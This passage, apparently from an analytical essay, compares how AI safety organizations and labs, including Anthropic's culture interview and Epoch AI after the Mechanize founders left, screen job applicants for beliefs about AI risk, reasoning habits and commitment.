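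The team also selects for an approach to research. It prefers producing evidence to advocating, and it concentrates on systems much more capable than today's. Google DeepMind said it described this approach mainly to attract people who are enthusiastic about it. It also acknowledged that the focus on future systems has likely made the team late to useful work on present ones. A critic of hiring for agreement would predict this sort of blind spot, though the team evidently noticed it.

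The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks applicants to agree with it about what the world should do. In its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI wrote that applicants should be broadly aligned with its values and willing to work toward its goals, which it summarized as the world needing to build an "Off Switch" for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier paper by MIRI's technical governance team, defines the term as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. The team believes the best way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI is an eventual halt, meaning a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI development until it can continue safely.

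The calibrated doubter could support an off switch as a precaution, just as a building owner who expects no fire installs an alarm. At a 3% risk estimate, the doubter would find it harder to support the halt itself. MIRI asked for people who are willing to work toward its goals, which doesn't require sharing every belief behind them, and who point out flaws in their own and others' thinking. A believer who puts the risk at 40% but thinks an international halt would backfire might fit worse than a doubter who thinks an off switch is a worthwhile precaution.

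Agreement has a more ordinary purpose for communications staff, who need to be able to argue a campaign group's case honestly. For 2026, MIRI planned to put "the MIRI worldview" in front of as many people as possible through newsletters, social media and work with YouTubers. A campaign group also needs someone to notice when its case is wrong, and it would be unwise to leave that to the people whose job is to promote it.

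OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks for agreement with a different goal. In *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, the company sought people who already think about these problems "night and day", share its mission to build safe and beneficial AGI, and align with its Charter, a statement of principles. Someone who believes that nobody should build AGI for decades could be as worried as any other applicant and still be unable to share that mission. One employer can therefore reject a person for fearing AI too little, while another rejects the same person for what they conclude from that fear.

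### Motivation, and evidence of it

Hiring requirements evidently differ considerably between safety teams at OpenAI. For another safety job, *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, the company wanted people motivated by making AI agents safe, even if their earlier work was outside safety or alignment. An engineer who had only recently become interested in safety could therefore qualify.

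Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In *We're hiring*, it says it wants people with an authentic motivation to work on AI safety, including the risks of losing control and of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. It also wants a "scientific mindset", which is close to low myside bias because it includes staying open to alternative explanations and not fitting the evidence to a preferred conclusion.

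The two demands are in tension. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, from 2025, describes the organization as primarily concerned with losing control of AI, particularly through scheming. A researcher hired for wanting to work on scheming has more reason than most to see it in an ambiguous result. The scientific mindset is a sensible safeguard, but the hiring process is much clearer about how it tests motivation. Apollo Research covers mission alignment in a 30-minute screening call and again in an hour-long final interview with its leaders. In between, candidates complete a take-home task of two to two and a half hours and typically have three hour-long interviews about the work. Apollo Research doesn't state which of these stages tests whether a candidate considers alternative explanations. The take-home task could test this by including a result with both a mundane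 explanation and an alarming one.

GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, does not require candidates to hold a particular estimate of the danger. Its *Research Fellow* calls for a strong interest in improving AI's lasting effects, broad familiarity with AI governance, and expertise in a relevant subject. Successful candidates will also likely show intellectual honesty and rigor. GovAI's *Research Scholar*, for a one-year visiting post, added receptiveness to feedback and asked for only some familiarity with the field.

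The research topics in the same documents suit both people who believe in AI risk and people who doubt it. GovAI wants to know how strong the evidence is for different hypothesized risks and how AI progress might reduce risks. Applicants go through a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, one or two paid work tests, two interviews and reference checks. The reasoning assessment presumably measures ability rather than a habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. An employer may learn more about honesty from the reference checks, if the referees have seen the applicant admit a mistake.

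Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, asks for a deep interest in AI safety and in mitigating potential risks, along with communication skills and, for technical jobs, relevant experience. It doesn't say how it would recognize that interest. Both someone who doubts AI risk and a believer who has only read about the subject could have it.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026). The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who also "care deeply about AI risk". Years of experience in the field mattered less. They wanted applicants who could explain in their own terms why the work matters and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected that conviction.

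Asking candidates to explain their reasons in their own words is a better test than asking them for a probability. The calibrated doubter could say that 3% is far too high for a risk of this size. The indifferent doubter would need more than a week of reading to answer follow-up questions convincingly. Career choices are harder to fake, but judging candidates by them favors people who could afford to make those choices. A parent who stayed in a well-paid job may care just as much as a graduate who took an unpaid fellowship.

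The interviews are weaker evidence than a survey because BlueDot Impact didn't name the organizations or report how many managers held each view. It also used the findings to promote its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal of motivation. If that is true, taking the course is an easy way for applicants to look committed, and the signal will weaken as more of them learn about it.

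According to BlueDot Impact, managers stress motivation partly because their organizations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI offered up to $445,000 a year plus equity for the job that called for people who think about misalignment night and day.

Training programs apply similar criteria before candidates reach employers. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, looks for people "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and responsible governance who already know the main models of AI risk. It selects about 4–7% of applicants. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants could do the research well and MATS takes five. Even if MATS uses commitment only to break ties, that may determine which 15 capable applicants it rejects.

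MATS also wants people who can demonstrate strong reasoning and research potential. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, further stages may include interviews, work tests, coding assessments and writing samples, depending on the track and mentor. MATS's choices affect other employers because Redwood Research directs people who want a fellowship to MATS, among others, and the UK's AI Security Institute treats MATS training as a useful sign in applicants. An organization that never asks about commitment may therefore still recruit people whom MATS selected for their commitment.

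### Employers that mostly list skills

METR's *Careers* lists the possible stages of an application: a code screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioral interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. It sets out no criteria for beliefs or dispositions. In its job listings, METR (2026) describes truth-seeking and honesty about results that contradict prevailing views as part of its workplace culture, not as requirements for applicants. Its cloud engineer listing requires at least eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure, but familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" is only a bonus.

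A fuller advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, comes closer to describing a disposition. METR wanted researchers who reliably notice important but subtle weaknesses in methods, and it evaluated candidates primarily through work tests. Work tests suit this trait because an employer can give every candidate a study with a known flaw and see who finds it. To check for myside bias, the employer could give half the candidates a flawed study that makes AI look dangerous and the other half a similar one that makes it look safe.

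As of August 2026, METR required software engineering skills, speed and attention to detail for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role. It also stated its own belief that policymakers and civil society should clearly understand the risks from AI. People who doubt these risks are large can agree with that, since good measurements might show that a risk is small. METR pays as much as OpenAI for such work, with a top listed salary of about $503,000, so it has less need than a small charity to rely on employees' devotion to its mission.

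The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also hires mainly by skill. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), its job posting for a team that studies whether tests of AI models can be trusted, required research scientists to read work critically, identify flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". It didn't require these skills of engineers, and familiarity with the alignment literature was useful but optional for scientists.

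A safety claim here is usually a developer's argument that its system is safe. Finding faults in such claims shows only part of open-mindedness, because a person may be very good at it and still accept weak evidence of danger. The more general requirement to identify flawed arguments covers arguments for both safety and danger. UK AISI listed a technical assessment, as well as research, behavioral and leadership interviews, but no test of belief in any particular risk.

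### The criteria side by side

In the table, "yes" means an employer asks for the quality in at least one of the documents described above, and "partly" means it asks for something similar or treats the quality as a bonus. The seriousness column includes stated motivation or commitment, because most employers describe seriousness in those terms.

| Organization | Conclusion | Familiarity | Disposition | Seriousness | Says how it assesses the quality? |
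|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No; wants reasoned views | Yes | Yes: openness, updating | Yes, in 2026 jobs | Work test and interviews, not matched to qualities |
| Google DeepMind | Yes: AGI may come soon and may be an existential risk | Not stated | Partly: comfort with uncertainty | Yes | Yes for mission alignment: application note |
| MIRI | Yes: the world needs an off switch | Yes | Partly: pointing out flaws | Yes | No |
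| OpenAI | Partly: shares the goal of building safe AGI | Yes, in one job | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Apollo Research | Partly: motivation tied to particular threat models | Yes, for research jobs | Yes: open to other explanations | Yes | Yes for mission alignment: first call and final interview |
| GovAI | No | Yes | Yes: intellectual honesty | Yes | Stages listed, not matched to qualities |
| Redwood Research | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes: deep interest | No |
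| MATS | No | Yes | Partly: strong reasoning | Yes | Stages listed, not matched to qualities |
| METR | No | Partly | Partly: noticing weak methods | Not stated | Mainly work tests |
| UK AISI | No | Partly | Yes, for scientists: finding flawed arguments | Not stated | Stages listed, not matched to qualities |

Eight of the ten employers ask for seriousness in some form, while only Google DeepMind and MIRI clearly ask for a conclusion. Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, a reader who thinks nobody would be motivated to work on scheming without believing in it would change Apollo Research's entry to "yes". Google DeepMind and Apollo Research explain where they look for mission alignment, but no employer in the table explains how it would tell an open-minded candidate from one who only sounds open-minded.

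The employers also ask for seriousness mainly as a feeling or an interest. In the criteria described here, none of them asks applicants for an example of a time they slowed down or stopped work because of a possible harm. Several, including Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR, do ask for speed. That is reasonable when people in the field expect to have little time, but interviewers who reward speed should also find out which steps a candidate refuses to skip.

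### What job advertisements leave out

A job advertisement shows what an employer says it wants, but the employer may hire quite different people. An organization could praise openness and then hire whoever agrees with the interviewer, or ask for commitment and then hire the best programmer. The listed criteria also aren't strict rules, since several of these employers, including Coefficient Giving and UK AISI, urge people to apply even if they are unsure they qualify.

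An organization that doesn't list a criterion publicly may still screen for it. METR may discuss motives in its behavioral interviews without mentioning this on its careers page, and Anthropic holds a separate culture interview. Readers also can't tell from lists of criteria how much disagreement an employer tolerates after hiring. Epoch AI and the research group Forethought, for example, employ people with conflicting views.

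An advertisement can also influence who applies. When Coefficient Giving announced its 2026 hiring round, it wrote that timelines to transformative AI appear to be shortening and that there may be only a few years to act. Someone who expects transformative AI to take several decades might decide the job is meant for other people and not apply. The employer's staff would then agree about timelines even if no interviewer had raised the subject.

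Employers seldom publish what happened to their applicants, although Open Philanthropy described a recruiting round it ran in 2018. An organization that wanted to know whether it favors believers in AI risk could ask every applicant for a probability of catastrophe and hide the answers from the people who score work tests and interviews. It could later compare the offers made to equally skilled believers and doubters. Interviewers might still guess a candidate's view, but a large gap in offers would be a reason to examine how they score interviews.

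## Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, interviews every applicant about values as well as skills. Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, has said the company asks candidates about unusual beliefs they hold and how they defended them, but isn't looking for any specific belief. If the interview works that way, Anthropic screens for a disposition, and on a much larger scale than the research nonprofits do. According to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

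### How the interview works

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview. All candidates take part in it, and they discuss a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. A former employee told Mills that Anthropic suggests questions but doesn't fully script them.

Failing the culture interview all but ends a candidate's chances at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which describes a hiring process of up to five rounds of interviews and tests. Interviewers ask about values, worldview and ethical dilemmas, and they expect candidates to think critically about Anthropic. These details come from a Bloomberg feature by Jo Constantz, published in late May 2026. Many other accounts draw on the same feature, so a detail that appears in several outlets may still come from one reporter.

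Giving the culture interview a near-veto is risky when the questions vary. Two equally good candidates may have quite different conversations with different employees, and excellent technical work can't make up for a low score from a strict interviewer.

### Defending a belief and giving one up

Asking about an unusual belief is a sensible way to look for independence. Someone who has defended an unpopular view among colleagues may also speak up when everyone else wants to release a model with an unexplained fault. Because the candidate chooses the belief, the interviewer can't simply judge the answer by whether it matches the company's opinions about AI.

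But defending an unpopular belief is different from revising one. The dogmatic believer among the four invented applicants could talk fluently about sticking to 95% while friends laughed. An interviewer could test whether candidates revise their beliefs by asking for the best argument against the unpopular belief, and then for a belief they once held just as firmly but have since given up.

Letting candidates choose which belief to defend also makes them hard to compare. One may defend eating insects, while another argues that Anthropic shouldn't exist. The second belief takes more nerve to defend in an Anthropic interview, and the interviewer's own opinion is more likely to affect the score.

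One researcher reportedly spoke of emotional dependence on chatbots and was turned down, which suggests that some criticism may be unwelcome. If the interviewer marked the researcher down for worrying about the wrong danger, Anthropic was screening for a particular view of AI risk. But a weak answer to another question would explain the rejection equally well. The researcher would have had trouble finding out the reason, because Anthropic's *Join the team* says the company gives no feedback on interviews. Daniela Amodei also told a Stanford audience, in an interview published by McDowell (2026), that safety includes users' wellbeing and child safety as well as preventing chemical and biological weapons, so the topic itself is less likely to have ruled the researcher out. A count of how many candidates raised similar worries and got offers would be better evidence.

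Anthropic's published values do include a mild belief about AI. Staff should "hold light and shade", meaning they recognize that AI could bring both unprecedented risks and unprecedented benefits. As with Google DeepMind's hiring post, the calibrated doubter could accept that, but someone who is sure the danger is imaginary could not. As at OpenAI, a person who wants all AI development to stop might also be a poor fit, because chief executive Dario Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

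### What Anthropic's leaders say they want

Boris Cherny, who runs the programming tool Claude Code, has come closer to describing belief revision. In *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*, Burleigh (2026) reported that Cherny likes generalists, people with low egos, and "empiricists" who learn from data. His example was someone with a brilliant idea who hears from a customer that it's wrong, accepts that it probably is, and tries something else.

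This is a good habit in a product team, which can find out within days that an idea has failed. But a single customer can be mistaken, so a well-calibrated person might become less confident after one complaint and drop the idea only after several. AI risk is a harder test of the habit because customer feedback can't show whether a catastrophe is coming.

A low ego helps people admit mistakes, but a modest person may also give in to whoever sounds most certain. Anthropic seems to want people who change their minds because of evidence rather than other people's opinions, but the two can be hard to distinguish from a candidate's own account. Someone who dropped an idea because the boss disliked it can easily say they did so because of the data. Cherny, speaking at a conference about what makes a good hire, didn't say how the culture interview tests for any of this.

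Daniela Amodei similarly said at Stanford that Anthropic hires people who are curious and smart and who want to learn and help. Curiosity is at least a habit of mind, but a curious person may read widely and still explain away evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs.

In November 2026, a few days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei discussed hiring with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei listed four types of people the company avoided even if they were highly skilled, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people* (2026). Gazete Oksijen reported that he preferred people with low egos who work well in a team and care about the public good, and that he turned down technically brilliant candidates who didn't fit in.

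Those preferences are mostly about character and teamwork. Judging "fit" can work against disposition screening, because a candidate who keeps asking for better evidence may be what a safety team needs and still seem like a poor fit to the people being asked. The occasion also matters, because JPMorgan was one of the banks leading the share sale, and Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) presented the conversation as a pitch to investors.

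### If the share price fell to zero

One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers choose their own wording.

Two former employees said that the process did not previously include this question. Posts on Blind, a site where people write anonymously about their workplaces, suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held a culture interview "since day one", so the interview is probably older than the question. Employees hired in different years therefore passed somewhat different interviews.

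A person familiar with the matter told Mills that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. If the source is right and every candidate has to pass the culture interview, Amodei had doubts about people who had passed it, which suggests he didn't trust it to screen out everyone who came for the money.

One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly, saying they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. This is a single anonymous account, and the interviewer's apparent reaction is weak evidence of how they scored the answer.

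In the applicant's account, the question is about how candidates would feel, and a serious person could feel terrible. An engineer hoping to pay off their parents' mortgage might be miserable about the shares and still think the company was right to stop. The employer needs to know whether that engineer would report the fault that makes stopping necessary. Like any hypothetical question, this one shows what candidates say about a situation they may never face.

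Marking people down for an honest answer could also backfire. Suppose that, out of 100 candidates, 20 wouldn't mind losing the money and 80 would. If half of the 80 admit it and the interviewer rejects them, 60 candidates pass, 40 of whom have misrepresented their feelings.

Anthropic could learn more about its employees' attitude to money from what they do with it than from what they say in an interview. The company has offered to match donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of an employee's grant, and employees who donate give up some of their own wealth. But the donations come too late to help with hiring, and a generous person can still be careless about safety.

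### What each question could reveal

The table shows which qualities each reported question could test. The question about a decision the candidate regrets comes from the *anthropic culture guide* by Exponent, a company that sells interview preparation.

| Question or topic | Belief about AI risk | Reasoning disposition | Seriousness about safety | Indifference to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual belief and how the candidate defended it | Only if the belief concerns AI | Independence; revision only with follow-up questions | Little | Little |
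| A moral quandary and how the candidate handled it | Little | Some, if the candidate explains what they weighed | A good deal, if other people could have been harmed | Some, if the choice cost the candidate money |
| A decision the candidate would now handle differently | Little | Some: admitting a mistake, with hindsight | Some, if the mistake put people at risk | Little |
| Criticism of Anthropic | Some: which dangers the candidate has in mind | Some: whether the criticism is fair | Some | Little |
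| The share price falling to zero for safety | Little: a doubter can also support a precaution | Little | Stated willingness only | Stated willingness only |

The moral quandary question is probably the best of these for judging seriousness, because it concerns something the candidate has already done. Candidates might describe a time they stopped work for safety reasons, which the other employers don't ask for in their published criteria. The interviewer can then ask who objected, what was lost because of the delay and what happened next. However, candidates can choose a quandary unrelated to safety, and people early in their careers may not have a good one to describe.

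None of the questions tests calibration in the technical sense, because none asks for a forecast.

### Coaching and the ban on AI

The Decoder reported that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on interview coaching, which current OpenAI and Anthropic employees provide anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. On those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year if it increases the chance of getting the job by at least 2.3 percentage points.

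Practice at sounding humble might spoil a test of character, though practice at solving technical problems doesn't. Exponent tells applicants to expect questions about moral conflicts at work and about their ability to reflect on mistakes without ego. An applicant who calmly describes a past failure may therefore have a low ego or may only have prepared for the question. Coaches who work at Anthropic could also know which answers their colleagues tend to like.

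Anthropic bars candidates from using AI during live interviews unless it says otherwise, because it wants to see how they think in real time. But Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages them to practice their answers with Claude beforehand. For example, it suggests asking Claude what Anthropic values in candidates, based on the company's public information.

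The ban on using AI during the interview stops candidates from reading out a chatbot's answer, but they can still recite one they rehearsed with a chatbot beforehand. Anthropic forbids using Claude to invent experiences, but an interviewer can check for this only by asking for details or speaking to someone who was there. Letting candidates prepare openly does help applicants without friends at the company find out what to expect.

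### Why low turnover and a strong culture prove little

According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026), Dario Amodei has credited the hiring rules with keeping employees at Anthropic and said that two people who left came back within two weeks. Employees also had a financial reason to stay. Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026) put the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the price of the November share sale. A typical employee probably had less, because an estimated 598 non-founder employees held over $100 million each, which raises the average.

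Most employees have also had little time to leave. If Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months, at least 82% of the staff had been there for less than two years.

Even a long record of low turnover wouldn't show that the interview selects careful thinkers, since people also like to stay where everyone agrees with them. Some departures may even be a sign that it selected well. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit over safety in September 2026 and later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Whether or not Coxon was right, leaving a well-paid job over possible harms is good evidence of seriousness, but it counts as a failure if the interview is judged by retention.

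Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This is some evidence against the interview, though it comes from only five people. Anthropic may have hired the wrong staff, or commercial pressure may have changed how good staff behaved. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, so the original culture may have come more from who applied than from how Anthropic interviewed them.

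Visitors' impressions can't settle the matter either. Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, found an unusually strong culture even for a technology company. An employer that hired only people who agreed about AI would probably make the same impression, but so might one that hired less selectively and worked hard on its culture afterwards. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spends a third or more of his time on culture. He regularly talks to the whole company for an hour about its direction.

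Anthropic could test the interview by comparing candidates' scores with their later conduct, such as whether they reported problems that delayed a release. But if it rejects nearly everyone who does badly, it has hardly any low scorers to compare with the rest. For a random group of applicants, it could record the scores but not use them in hiring decisions.

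## Epoch AI and Forethought: employing people who disagree

An employer can learn little from an interview about what staff will do years later, when they disagree with their colleagues and have other job options. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, faced this problem publicly in 2025. Later that year, staff at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, openly discussed how much disagreement their small team could benefit from.

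### Three people leave Epoch AI to automate work

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. Its stated goal was to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Mechanize measured its market by the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Barnett had already left Epoch AI, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Epoch AI reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck.

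Part of the anger was about money. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a $1.96 million grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists another $8.5 million from the same funder in April 2025, the month of the announcement. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that money meant to make AI safer had supported people who would now speed up its development.

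One commenter there asked whether Epoch AI might owe donors a refund. In early 2023 it was raising money to last until September 2025, so its outlook could have changed while it was still spending their donations. But the commenter also saw a good counterargument, that donors had paid for forecasts and data and had received them. In its 2022 grant description, Open Philanthropy said Epoch AI's work was to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast transformative AI, which people can do equally well whether or not they are skeptical about AI risk.

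Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in the discussion that his views differed from his employees' and that the organization held a range of views, which he thought important for working out what will happen. He had helped start Epoch AI to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he changed his mind often and didn't have time to announce every change. He also pointed out that the *AI 2027* scenario relied heavily on Epoch AI's research, although he disagreed with the scenario's perspective.

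A funder who had backed Sevilla for being worried about AI would have ended up with a less worried director. Disposition screening is supposed to select people who change their minds in response to evidence, so the change isn't a failure of disposition. Sevilla's own account isn't enough to establish whether the evidence justified it. But *AI 2027* used Epoch AI's data, which is a good sign that people who disagree with the director can still trust the work.

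### The case for more careful hiring

Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety on the forum, concluded that organizations need to be more careful about whom they hire as forecasters and testers. Leong didn't want them to hire only believers, because varied viewpoints help counter bias. But Leong worried that people in the field would stop talking freely to forecasters, who depend on those conversations, if the forecasters might use what they hear to speed up AI.

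Leong also argued that a job gives people power they keep after they leave, so an employer who considers only how well a candidate will do the work is short-sighted. In Leong's view, someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible might deserve that power even if their views were the opposite of the employer's, and shared values matter when an employer can't count on those qualities. This position is much closer to screening for disposition than to requiring agreement.

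But more careful hiring wouldn't have kept out Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI and was its associate director from the beginning. Before the split, Epoch AI advertised for an economist who would study AI deployment and automation and report to Besiroglu. Only the funders and the other founders could have vetted a co-founder. Barnett had also been open about holding unusual views on AI risk, so a funder worried about the staff's opinions could have asked.

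Another commenter thought the mistake was in how Epoch AI chose its projects and leaders. An employer can hire a dissenter as a researcher without letting them decide what the organization works on. Leong doubted that this would work for long, because it is hard to keep refusing to promote a competent employee without explaining why.

Leong thought it was telling that three people had left the same organization. But they made a joint decision to start a company together, so their departure is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Leong also expected that Epoch AI would probably have more trouble raising money, since donors would have to weigh its research against what former staff might do. That hasn't happened with its long-standing funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7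 million in October.

### A dilemma and a third option

Yarrow Bouchard replied to Leong that an organization can't have both varied viewpoints and a guarantee about what staff do later. It can accept that people with different views will act on them, perhaps by founding a company they think is good for the world. Or it can hire only people who expect AGI soon and think it very dangerous, but its forecasts will then lean towards those conclusions. Bouchard noted that one of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away, and said it had been refreshing to hear that from someone in the field.

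David Mathers answered that there are more kinds of people than this. Some expect AGI late but think it will be dangerous, and some have no firm idea when it will come but think the risk is high whenever it does. Mathers thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was low, but would still take a chance of one in a thousand very seriously. Hiring such people would give a forecasting group a wide range of views about timelines, which is much of what it needs. But they would all have reason to oppose speeding up AI. Barnett, who started the argument, favors speeding it up, so Mathers's list leaves out dissenters like him.

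Leong's own answer came from ChatGPT, though Leong had read every word and fully endorsed it. It advised organizations to "hire for epistemic virtue, not belief conformity" and to combine this with strict norms on later conduct. Researchers could hold any view about timelines or economic effects if they argued in good faith and with humility, but they would have to accept that certain actions betray the mission, such as leaving to found a company that speeds up AI. ChatGPT compared them to journalists who disagree about politics but all refuse bribes from the people they cover.

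The comparison with bribery is weak. Taking a bribe is wrong whatever a journalist's politics, but founding Mechanize is a betrayal only if speeding up AI does harm, and the founders deny that it does. When someone in a parallel discussion asked Leong what information the founders had misused, Leong replied that they were recklessly accelerating AI, at least in Leong's view. Under a norm that defines misuse this way, people would have to act as though they held a belief they reject.

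A critic of the third option made a similar objection. Few people would sign a contract that stopped them from founding an AI company after they left, and such a contract would probably be illegal. A weak informal norm would be useless, and a strong one would lead people who disagreed with it to refuse the job, so the employer would be selecting for belief after all. ChatGPT's answer had conceded much of this, warning that variety could collapse if only worried people were willing to follow the rules.

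How much variety an employer loses depends on what the norm forbids. Suppose ten applicants who are worried about AI risk and ten who aren't, all equally able, consider a job that requires a promise.

| Promise required | Worried applicants who accept | Unworried applicants who accept | Worried share of those who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Never use confidential information for private gain | 10 | 9 | 53% |
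| Do nothing that speeds up AI for three years after leaving | 9 | 3 | 75% |

Both groups give up about the same amount by making the promise about confidential information, so it hardly changes who takes the job. Worried applicants give up very little by promising not to speed up AI, because most of them didn't want to anyway. That promise mainly drives away the people whose different opinions the employer wanted.

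One of Leong's critics similarly argued that a general duty never to use what you learned from people against their interests would be much harder to follow than a specific duty that people can understand, such as doctors' duty to keep patients' records private. The general duty would also apply to employees who left OpenAI because they thought it was unsafe and then used their experience to criticize it.

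The narrower promise probably wouldn't have stopped Mechanize, since nobody in these discussions showed that the founders had used confidential material or broken a specific commitment. An employer could also ask staff to disclose plans for a company early and to step back from related projects until they leave. That would keep colleagues and outside contacts from unknowingly sharing information with a future competitor, and people could accept it whatever their opinions.

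Epoch AI discloses that it receives funding from, and has contracts with, organizations that include large AI labs. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. An employer with such contracts would have to explain them if it forbade its staff to help AI developers. Work like FrontierMath can both inform the public and help a developer, so staff may reasonably disagree about what help is acceptable.

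### Bad reasoning or different values

Better disposition screening would have helped only if Mechanize's founders had reasoned badly, and Kulveit thought they had. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* calls a Mechanize blog post, which treated the course of technology as inevitable, an example of smart people finding clever justifications for doing harm. In Kulveit's view, the post ignored inconvenient considerations, including the possibility that humanity could become better at choosing which technologies to develop.

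If that is right, the founders showed myside bias, and money may have made it worse. A commenter on Leong's post worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their not changing their minds. People whose job is to prevent AI catastrophes have a similar incentive to keep thinking that catastrophes are likely, though they are usually paid less.

The founders may instead have reasoned carefully and reached a conclusion their critics dislike. Barnett wrote that faster AI development would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm great enough to outweigh them. Another commenter considered three explanations: the founders knew they were doing harm, they had deceived themselves, or they honestly thought the company was good for the world. The commenter doubted the first two because all three founders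 had expressed skepticism about AI risk for some time.

A view stated in public before there was money in it is less likely to be an excuse for taking the money. This is decent evidence for the founders' honesty, but people can gradually adopt beliefs that suit the work they hope to do. Ryan Greenblatt raised a different doubt in Leong's thread. Greenblatt was sympathetic to the idea that founding Mechanize was unlikely to be the best altruistic choice even for someone who shared the founders' views, partly because cooperating with people who disagree has some value.

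Sevilla gave the clearest example of a difference in values. On X, he considered a deal in which waiting 100 years would cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would refuse it, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. He added that he didn't think people actually face this choice. Someone who cares as much about future generations as about people alive today would probably accept the deal.

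Sevilla and that person could agree on every probability, and both be perfectly calibrated, but still disagree about whether to speed up AI. Asking them for the chance of catastrophe or studying their forecasting records would not reveal this disagreement. An employer who wants to know would have to ask candidates whether they would speed up AI if they had the chance, and should admit that this is screening for values. None of the four invented applicants covers the case of a person who reasons well, takes possible harms seriously and still decides that the benefits of speed are worth the risk.

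Self-deception and honest disagreement could both have led to the Mechanize announcement, so the case can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show that doubters are more likely to leave and speed up AI. Sevilla supports faster AI development too, but he turned down chances to join major AI labs because he thought Epoch AI's work did more good. Testing whether doubt predicts this kind of career move would require recording the beliefs of new staff at many organizations and tracking what they did after leaving.

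### How Epoch AI describes its hiring

Epoch AI still doesn't appear to ask applicants to hold any particular belief about AI risk. In 2026, its *Join us in understanding the path of AI* describes the team as multidisciplinary and driven by curiosity. The staff commitments in its *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* include updating research in response to evidence and critique, but don't mention a view about AI risk or restrict what staff may do after they leave.

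According to Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*, reviewers see partly anonymized applications where possible. Candidates answer screening questions that take between 20 minutes and a few hours, and some then have an interview with one to three staff members. Anonymity should stop reviewers from favoring people they know from the AI safety community. But it ends at the interview, and it can't hide a candidate's opinions if a screening question asks about the future of AI.

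Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, a 2026 advertisement, invites applications regardless of background, experience or credentials. It asks for curiosity and fast learning, and tells applicants not to send a cover letter. Without a letter, they have less opportunity to claim a concern about AI that they don't feel. Google DeepMind's safety team, by contrast, encourages a note about why the applicant wants to join.

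In another 2026 advertisement, Epoch AI sought someone to run its recruiting. The duties include reviewing each hiring round and dealing with recurring mistakes, so that person could check whether interviewers favor candidates who agree with them. But the duties are mostly about running the process well, and don't suggest that Epoch AI changed its criteria because of Mechanize.

### Forethought's open invitation

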